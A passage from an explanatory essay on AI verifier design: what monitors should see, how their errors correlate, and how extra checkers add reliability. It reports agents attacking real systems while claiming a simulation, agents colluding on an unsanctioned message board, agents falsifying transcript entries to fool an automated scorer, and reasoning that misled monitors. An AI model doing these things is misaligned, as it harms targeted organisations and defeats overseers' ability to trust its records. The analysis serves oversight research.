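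Kim and Khashabi's results support this step most directly, but their fresh verifier was the same model in a new session, so it presumably had the same blind spots. Whether a different model would do better depends on how much its errors overlap with the first model's. A verifier that reads the worker's private reasoning may also be persuaded by it, even when nobody has appealed.

### The objection that a firm verifier can't learn

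A verifier that nobody can persuade will never correct its own mistakes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which considers models as aids to legal decisions, describes the need for a decision-maker to be open to compelling arguments without being overly impressionable.

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had panels of three copies of a model debate exam questions and counted how often the majority changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. They calculated that if every panel had kept its first answer, this would have prevented 251 new errors but lost 804 corrections across 6,525 debates. Such firmness would be worthwhile only if a new error were more than 3.2 times as harmful as a missed correction.

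A shop might accept that ratio, given what double refunds cost, but the ratio also depends on the model. On hard mathematics problems, one small reasoning model lost 72 of the 1,037 answers its panel had right and corrected 22 of the 80 it had wrong. Another lost 7 of 1,155 and corrected 20 of 61. Both started with far more right answers than wrong ones, as a good verifier would, but only the second corrected more answers than it lost.

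The objection is therefore a valid argument against a rule that verdicts never change. Private reflection is also not a full substitute for hearing from others. When Li and colleagues had reasoning models revise their answers alone, the models got fewer answers right than after a debate, although for some models the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The appeals procedure still allows corrections, but fewer kinds of them. An appeal can succeed by pointing to an overlooked line, even though the line was there all along. The procedure loses the corrections that come from a looser exchange, in which the verifier reconsiders and gets it right although nobody can name the mistake. Some of the 804 corrections may have been of that kind, but Li and colleagues' counts don't show how many. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, so a designer should try it on disputes with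 known answers and count both the sound changes it fails to rescue and the faulty ones it lets through.

Such a trial would still cover only rejections, because the worker has no reason to contest an approval. To correct mistaken approvals, the shop would also have to let other people appeal. The bookkeeper who finds two payments for one returned jacket, for example, has the kind of evidence the procedure requires.

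## What should a verifier be allowed to see?

Most current AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a designer has to decide whether the verifier reads it. Suppose the shop's worker writes, while preparing the refund change, that a request without a reply has failed and can safely be sent again. A trusting verifier might accept this claim without checking it, while a more sceptical one would recognise it as the assumption to test. A verifier that sees only the code can't be misled by the claim, but it also can't use it to decide what to test.

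### The same monitor with and without the reasoning

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

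Anthropic then replayed three of the transcripts to see which of its monitors would have raised an alarm. An offline monitor, which reads records after the event and doesn't block anything, flagged only about 1% of the actions in Mythos 5's full transcript, so it would probably have missed the incident. The same monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls (the commands and other requests through which an agent acts) and their results. With the reasoning included, it had treated Mythos 5's statements about a simulation as true and classified the activity as allowed.

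In another incident, involving an internal research model, removing the reasoning would probably have had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged the incident only because the model had noticed the harm it caused and described it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the messages, tool calls or results. Anthropic suggests that the rest of the transcript may not have clearly shown that any harm had occurred.

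The worker's account can mislead a verifier in some cases and be its only clue in others, and a designer can't tell in advance which will happen.

### A classifier that never reads the agent's explanations

Anthropic has made this choice for Claude Code, its coding agent, which originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of these requests, and people who see many of them stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that several subscription plans would start in this mode, so many users now rely on the classifier without having chosen it.

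Anthropic strips out Claude's own messages, so the classifier sees only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. The blog gu-log (2026) explains that Claude's messages can be persuasive, for example when Claude claims a permission that the user never gave. The user's messages stay in so that the classifier can compare each action with what the user asked for.

The classifier doesn't see tool results either, so it has less information than the offline monitor had even when that monitor wasn't shown the reasoning. A separate probe checks the results for text that seems intended to take control of the agent, and warns the agent about it. Leaving the results out presumably protects the classifier from such text too.

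Anthropic replayed the same three transcripts through this classifier. Each percentage below is the share of the model's actions that a verifier flagged or would have blocked.

| Transcript | Offline monitor, with reasoning | Offline monitor, without reasoning | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 1% | about 50% | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 50% | not reported | 55% |
| Internal research model | incident flagged because the model described the harm | probably missed | 7% |

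Only the two monitor results for Mythos 5 come from a comparison that changed only the reasoning. The classifier has a different purpose and different instructions. Anthropic suspects that the instruction not to block legitimate security exercises explains its 7%, because the internal model's run looked unusually like one.

All three transcripts contained real attacks, so the replay measured recall but not false alarms. A monitor that can't see the reasoning may also flag a lot of harmless work. Anthropic's other classifiers, which stop people from using its models for cyberattacks, would have blocked all three incidents, but Anthropic leaves them off during cybersecurity tests because they flag so much there.

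### Readers who adopt the writer's view

People can also be too ready to accept a model's account. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief was therefore probably not the main reason for its actions.

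In another of Anthropic's tests, fresh copies of Mythos 5 read each tool result from the incident without the earlier context. They were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system, which suggests that the original's failure was not simply a fixed blind spot of the model. A copy of the worker may therefore be a more useful verifier than it sounds, provided that it doesn't inherit the worker's line of thought.

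A larger investigation had the same problem in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

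The evidence included roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

These analysis agents often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious software change under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a second AI analyst then suggested the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

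The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Wijk and colleagues had to rely substantially on the agents, and they warn that their report may therefore be too charitable to the attackers. A verifier's summaries can pass its bias on to people who never read the worker's account.

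It isn't clear how much the attackers' reasoning contributed to this bias. The analysis agents read it together with the actions and messages, and the report doesn't describe a comparison like Anthropic's, in which the reasoning was removed. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, so it may have been lenient toward agents like itself. Different prompts improved the results somewhat. The investigators think a human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human could have read that much in six days.

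### Why actions alone are not a safe record

Showing verifiers only what the agent did, as these cases might suggest, works only if the record of its actions is accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts, the agent had made at least one entry misrepresent what it had done. All the examples they found were small experiments, although more sophisticated tampering would have been harder to spot.

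The agents wanted to tamper because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts. They didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, and they often discussed the tampering openly in it. A verifier that saw only the actions would have missed the clearest evidence that the record of them was unreliable.

A record can also fail to reach the verifier. Anthropic used an AI agent to assemble the transcripts for its first search, about 141,000 in which it believed its models could have had internet access. The agent missed some, including the one with the fourth incident, which was found only when Anthropic gathered more transcripts for METR. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Whoever selects the verifier's material limits what it can find, so the worker shouldn't select it, and the log should be kept where the worker can't change it.

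### What happens when the reasoning counts against the worker

The Hugging Face agents were candid in their reasoning, but training can make a model less so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%. A monitor that read the reasoning would have reported a large improvement, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

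The shop doesn't train its own models, so it depends on the developer to avoid this mistake, but it could still make a milder version when choosing a model. If the engineer tries several and keeps the one that triggers the fewest alarms about its reasoning, she may be choosing the one whose reasoning mentions the least.

Economists have studied a more general form of the problem. In the standard theory of enforcement, breaking a rule doesn't pay if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. Suppose that an agent gains 10 points in training by breaking a rule and loses 1,000 if the developer catches it. Checking a random 2% of its work creates an expected penalty of 20 points, which is enough to deter it. But if the agent can hide the evidence three times out of four, the expected penalty falls to 5 points and breaking the rule pays. (These numbers are invented.)

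Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, conclude that when agents can conceal misconduct, stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden. Rare checks can still deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which work will be checked. If the agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains from misconduct, for example by giving credit for stopping when a task is impossible. Gans and Holden apply this to the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents put great effort into defeating a check that OpenAI's grader didn't perform.

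Leaving the reasoning unpenalised may not be enough to keep it honest. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that if breaking a safety rule earns more reward on average than following it, even after penalties, training can favour reasoning that justifies the violation, although nobody scores that reasoning.

Anthropic's measurements give some reason to doubt that this is happening on a large scale. In five of its models, mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes, and the rate did not rise during training. But another AI model counted these episodes by reading the transcripts, so it may have missed those where the biased reasoning was more convincing.

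The reasoning may also become less useful over time. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A system that depends on readable reasoning today may need another source of evidence in a year or two.

### Reading actions and reasoning separately

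A verifier that reads only the reasoning can find intentions, doubts and assumptions that the actions don't reveal. It will miss anything the worker leaves out, and it can't tell whether the worker did what it wrote. Also showing it the actions solves the second problem, but Anthropic's monitor saw both the reasoning and the actions and flagged only 1% of Mythos 5's actions.

Another option is to use two verifiers that don't see each other's verdicts. One reads the task, the actions and their results, and judges whether the work is acceptable. The other reads the worker's reasoning and looks for admissions of harm, doubts the worker set aside, and assumptions it never tested. Either can raise an alarm that the other can't cancel, so the worker's reasoning can count against its work but never in its favour. Common-law courts make a similar distinction when they accept second-hand reports of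 a statement because it went against the speaker's interests.

This design would probably have caught all three incidents that Anthropic replayed. The verifier that doesn't see the reasoning would have caught Mythos 5, the verifier that does see it would have caught the internal research model, and either would probably have caught Opus 4.7. But this is a prediction from three transcripts, and Anthropic's assessment doesn't report testing the design.

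With an ordinary fault like the shop's double refund, the first verifier might see familiar retry code and passing tests, and approve the change. The second might list "a request without a reply has failed" as an untested assumption. The engineer would then add a test in which the simulated provider pays but its reply gets lost, and the customer would receive two refunds.

This works only if the worker wrote the assumption down. If it never considered lost replies, its reasoning contains no clue, and the shop needs other evidence, such as the payment provider's records. The same may have been true of the internal research model's attack, where the transcript contained little sign of harm apart from the model's own words.

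Separate readings take more work and raise more false alarms. If each verifier wrongly flags 5 out of 100 sound changes, the two together will flag between 5 and 10, depending on how much their flags overlap. The verifiers will also reject some work that a good explanation would have justified, though the worker can still submit evidence on appeal.

Claude Code also lets the agent continue after a mistaken block. The agent sees the reason for the block and can look for a safer approach or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

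### Other reviewers' opinions

A verifier or arbiter may also see other reviewers' opinions. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (December 2026) described an experiment in which nine AI models acted as adjudicators for a scientific conference. After reading reviews by other AI models, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the original human reviews instead, a majority agreed with the rejection.

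*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviewers with the recorded judgements of human reviewers on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. All nine adjudicators contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they had AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they had human reviews.

Part of this difference is expected, because the conferences had the same human reviews when they made their decisions, so adjudicators who read those reviews were more likely to agree with them. The conferences may also have been wrong about some papers. But the case still shows that a unanimous vote can be weak evidence, since all nine adjudicators had read the same AI reviews and anything misleading in those reviews could have affected every vote.

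Newsroom America reports that when the AI reviewers read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. Wei, Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

In the first step of the appeals procedure, each verifier records its verdict before it sees anyone else's, which protects the first opinions from this influence. The verifiers can still discuss the work afterwards, but it is less clear whether they should. *The Cost Of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of ten copies of a small model on difficult questions and found that the agents did better when they corrected their answers in isolation than when they debated without guidance. But Li and colleagues' reasoning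 models did better after a debate. Recording the first verdicts separately at least lets a designer compare them with the verdicts after discussion and find out whether discussion helps that panel.

The worker's answer can influence a verifier in the same way. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) examines whether a model that answers questions well on its own also reviews well after reading another model's answer. Four models independently answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and each then reviewed the other three models' answers. A designer can run a smaller version on tasks with known answers by having the verifier solve each task before it reads the worker's solution. If the verifier often gives up a correct answer after reading a wrong one, then in real use it should commit to its own answer before reading the worker's, at least on tasks short enough to do twice.

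Sealing keeps reviewers from influencing one another, but it can't reveal what none of them noticed. When Wei, Mueller and colleagues pooled the reviews of eight models from different families, the combined list still left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

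## Do different checkers miss the same errors?

Checkers that never see one another's verdicts can still miss the same errors. Two checkers have *correlated errors* if they are wrong about the same items more often than they would be by chance. The stronger the correlation, the less a second checker adds. Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed, when they tried to make programs reliable by having several people write versions of the same program.

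### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. The method relies on versions failing independently. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then both fail on only one in a million. By the mid-1980s, the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and Swedish railway signalling were running pairs of separately written programs.

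Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested program from an earlier project.

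Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 inputs with two or more failures, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the students independently made the same mistake. One task was to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of those cases. This mistake made one of their programs fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

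Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which the earlier project had helped to debug. They also suggested that compilers and tests may catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the shared ones. Something similar could happen in a chain of verifiers, where each one sees only the faults that earlier ones let through.

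### Why independent work produces shared mistakes

The year before, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why separate work is not enough. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives

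P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence predicts. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is never negative, so joint failures are more common than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to checkers, with faults in place of inputs. Suppose the shop adds a second verifier, and each verifier misses 5 of the 20 faulty changes on average. Sixteen of the faults are ordinary, and each verifier has a 1/8 chance of missing each one. The other four are hard, and the chance rises to 3/4. On average, both verifiers miss the same 2.5 faults (16 × 1/64 + 4 × 9/16), twice the 1.25 expected if their misses were independent overall (20 × ¼ × ¼), even though they have nothing in common except that they find the same faults hard.

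This result assumes that everyone works in a similar way. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe Littlewood and Miller's extension to two programs written using deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance of the two patterns replaces the variance and, unlike the variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the programs fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

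Popov and Littlewood think negative covariance is unlikely in software development, but it is easier to imagine among checkers. The shop's bookkeeper, who compares refunds with returned goods, easily notices a double payment that is hard to spot in the code, but she would miss most other bugs.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The study used the original specification, five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 planned programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

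On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The excess is smaller than in 1986, but it doesn't show that agents are more varied than students. In each experiment, one unreliable program produced more than half of the failures, which raises the expected number of coincidences.

Changing the agent or the programming language helped only a little. When two programs came from different agent products and both failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs 55% of the time. For pairs from the same product, the figure was 65%. For pairs in different languages, it was also 55%.

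Ron and colleagues traced many of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The most common mistake occurred when a program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. It calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in line, that circle is enormous, and a much smaller one would hold them. The specification was also unclear about which of two angles to compare with a limit. The two readings are mathematically equivalent but give different answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

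Clearer wording would fix the angle problem but might not fix the circle problem, which is a mistake in geometry. Designers should expect verifiers that all read the same specification to be misled by the same ambiguities.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three were wrong. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

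Part of this improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures each, and compared with that, the fall to 131 looks more modest. Voting could not correct a mistake that two members of a group shared. Groups that failed at least once averaged about 416 failures, close to the 419 joint failures found among the programs in each language.

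### Do language models make the same mistakes?

These programs all solved one problem. Studies of language models cover many more questions, and they also find a great deal of overlap.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of the excess is unsurprising because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but a verifier that makes the same tempting mistake as a worker will still approve the worker's answer.

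More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They used a different measure, which subtracts the agreement that two models would reach by chance given their accuracy and takes into account how much probability each model assigns to each answer.

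Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But when the same questions came with multiple-choice options, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Similarity still predicted higher marks after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

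*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a larger correlation among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while studies of human forecasters typically find 0.1 to 0.3. The effective number of checkers, meaning the number of independent checkers that would provide as much information as these three, was therefore well below three.

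This figure probably overstates how much the models' blind spots overlap. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If three forecasters sensibly give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have an error of −0.9, even though none of them overlooked anything. The human figures also come from other research, so they may not be comparable. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of a yes, which is better evidence of a shared blind spot.

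All three studies used models that are old by late-2026 standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but if the trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found has continued, different models will share more of the mistakes that remain.

### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

The worst outcome for a pair of checkers is *false agreement*, in which both accept the same false claim or faulty output, because then nobody raises an objection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, break it down into two parts:

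FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

- FA is the rate of false agreement, the share of false claims that both checkers accept.
- *p*₁ is the share of false claims that the first checker accepts, and *p*₂ is the share that the second accepts.
- ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one checker's mistakes tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 if both accept exactly the same false claims. It is negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

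The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each checker gets a score of 1 when it accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one. The average product of their scores is FA, which equals the product of their average scores, *p*₁*p*₂, plus the covariance. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, which are the square roots in the formula.

In the shop example with four hard faults, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 0.25 and ρ is one third. The first and second terms are both 0.0625, so 12.5% of the faulty changes, or 2.5 out of 20, get past both verifiers. FA can't be higher than the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂, since two checkers can't share more mistakes than the better one makes.

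Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 models from five families, using true-or-false claims from five datasets. They obtained verdicts by asking the model whether each claim was true and, separately, by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

When the two methods were adjusted to accept equally many claims, false agreement was 13.3% for the models' answers and 9.1% for one type of probe. The probes' errors were no less correlated (ρ = 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the answers). Nearly all of the improvement came from the first term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4% because the probes were more accurate. Even so, the second probe in a pair exposed only about two in five of the better probe's mistakes.

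### Certifying shared errors without an answer key

Using the formula requires knowing which claims are false, and in real use nobody does. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without this knowledge, that checkers share some errors. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each checker about both separately. For example, they pair "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72".

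A checker that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two checkers each accept both, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of pairs in which this happens is called the *consistency floor*, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower than this.

Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, and the real rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other four, at least one checker accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip.

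When both checkers flip the same pair, their answers are as consistent as those of two checkers that are both right. The two cases differ only in which claim is true, so no analysis of the verdicts can distinguish them. A low floor therefore doesn't show that the checkers are accurate. Developers could even lower it by training checkers to be more consistent without making them any more accurate.

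In practice, the floor certified 30–78% of the false agreement in the models' answers, after an adjustment for their tendency to say yes, and 5–77% for the probes. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what two models both accepted was false, but the floor could prove only 2–11%. The proof also fails if a badly written pair contains two true claims or two false ones.

The shop's engineer could ask two verifiers whether the change "can pay a customer twice" and whether it "never pays a customer twice". If both verifiers accepted both claims, she would know something was wrong. But a verifier that overlooks lost replies will probably reject the first claim and accept the second. If both verifiers have that blind spot, their answers will be consistent and she will get no warning.

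To find some of these hidden cases, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by how unsure the less confident probe was. With one type of probe, 23% of the most uncertain tenth were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both probes accepted. This method requires access to a model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model from its developer doesn't have.

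### Is a different model family different enough?

Designers often hear that verifiers should come from different model families. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, for example, recommends AI judges with "meaningfully different training lineages", along with human review and rule-based checks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) draws on theory to suggest changing the model family, the kind of data the verifier reads or the source of its evidence.

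In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation for one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26. False agreement fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. For the other type of probe, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The effect is small partly because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. Also, two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs. They were less accurate than average, which made mixing look worse. Without them, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across families for the first type of probe, and 8.4% both within and across families for the second.

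Individual pairs varied far more than this, from 0.5% to 29%. Gorbett and colleagues therefore advise designers to measure how many errors a particular pair shares on work like their own, instead of relying on model family names.

Kim and colleagues likewise found that a shared developer explains only part of the overlap. Two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than similar models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and about 7 on the other.

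The evidence for mixing model families is strongest when the verifier judges another model's work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models solve problems from nine benchmarks and then judge the solutions. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a system kept generating new solutions until the verifier accepted one. The improvement was largest when the verifier and the solver came from different families, and smallest when a model judged its own solutions. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

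Some of this advantage may come from differences in solver strength. A strong verifier's relatives tend to be strong too, while other families include weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to catch and leave more room for improvement. Similarity between solver and verifier could plausibly explain the rest. A solver has already accepted its own wrong answer, and a closely related model may well accept it too. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that none of their models had written, and they note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

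The case for choosing a verifier from a different family than the worker is therefore stronger than the case for requiring two verifiers of the same work to come from different families. Neither is guaranteed to help, since Ghafouri found that verifiers were not lenient toward their own family after adjusting for the types of error.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) shows that a difference in ability can easily be mistaken for a benefit of using different models. Song tested reviewers on 30 samples (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 43% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57%.

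The mixed pair's advantage may not come from mixing, because GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces for which two reviews by GPT-5.4 succeeded, those reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The mixed pair also found fewer errors than it would have if its reviewers had been independent. Given how many errors each found alone, we would expect an independent pair to find about 96, but the mixed pair found 85.

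The comparison may also be unfair to Claude. A program matched the reviews against Korean descriptions of the errors, and many of Claude's reviews were in English. Song also warns that the headline result came from one of the best of several possible pairings of the same reviews. Across all the pairings, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30–43%.

A designer can also keep the same model and vary how it works. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn descriptions of programming tasks into precise formal specifications. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. When they were in different languages, the figures were 21.9% and 5.7%. The gain is modest, but it doesn't require a model from a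 second developer.

### When a more accurate checker beats a more different one

The formula lets a designer weigh a verifier's accuracy against how much its errors differ from another verifier's. Suppose the shop has two verifiers from the same family that each miss 25% of faults, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, as in the first type of probe. Then 13% of the faulty changes will get past both. If the engineer replaces one with an equally accurate verifier from another family, and the correlation falls to 0.26, this drops to about 11%.

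She could get the same result by staying with the original family and finding a verifier that misses 20% of faults instead of 25%. If the other family's verifier misses more than about 31% of faults, switching to it makes false agreement worse. When changing families reduces the correlation by only 0.1, a fairly small difference in accuracy can outweigh that reduction.

This calculation assumes that the more accurate verifier's errors are no more correlated with the first verifier's, which Kim, Goel and their colleagues give reason to doubt. If the correlation rose from 0.36 to about 0.46, the more accurate verifier would bring no improvement. The correlations come from probes judging simple claims, so the shop would have to measure its own.

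A much weaker verifier is usually a poor choice, even if it is very different. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, cheap model, reviewed the work no better than the model that had written it.

The verifier's accuracy also depends on whose work it checks. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to verify answers to school mathematics problems from increasingly large worker models. A measure of how often the verifier accepted wrong answers rose from 0.12 with the smallest worker to 0.55 with a much larger one. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any given verifier to catch, whether or not the worker and verifier are related. A team that upgrades its worker therefore needs to measure its verifier's accuracy again.

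Adding a verifier that misses different faults can still help much more than adding a more accurate one, if the difference is large enough. Suppose, as before, that the shop's verifier misses five of the 20 faults, all of them double payments. The engineer could add a far more accurate verifier that misses only two, but if those two are also double payments, both verifiers will approve them.

Or she could have a machine compare refunds with returned goods, as the bookkeeper does, in a trial run before each change goes live. Suppose this catches all five double payments and nothing else. It misses 15 of the 20 faults, so it is a poor general checker. But it catches exactly the faults that the verifier misses, so ρ is −1, the two terms of the formula cancel out, and no faulty change gets past both checkers.

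## How much reliability does another checker add?

The shop's verifier and its refund comparison each catch exactly what the other misses. A designer who adds a checker can seldom count on that, and usually gets a second verifier much like the first. How much the second verifier helps depends on how many errors the two share and on the rule that combines their verdicts into one decision.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

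The case for large panels goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analysed majority votes. Suppose that each voter is right with probability *p*, and that one voter's mistake tells us nothing about whether the others are mistaken. A majority of three is right if all three voters are right or exactly two are, which has probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

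If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2% and a majority of nine 98.0%. Condorcet's jury theorem generalises this to show that if each voter is right more than half the time, a larger panel is always more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

When *p* is below one half, the theorem implies that every added pair of voters makes the majority less accurate. A verifier with good overall recall can still have a blind spot, a particular kind of fault that it catches far less than half the time. Suppose three verifiers each catch one double payment in ten, independently. A majority vote would catch only 2.8% of double payments, while a rule that lets any single rejection stop a change would catch 27%.

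The theorem also requires the voters to be independent. If nine voters always make the same mistakes, the panel is right as often as any one of them.

### A second verifier for the shop

Suppose the shop's worker writes 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. Each available verifier misses 20% of the faults and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound changes. One verifier on its own therefore lets 20 faulty changes through and rejects 45 sound ones. The engineer adds a second, equally accurate verifier, and a change now passes only if both approve it. (These numbers are invented too.)

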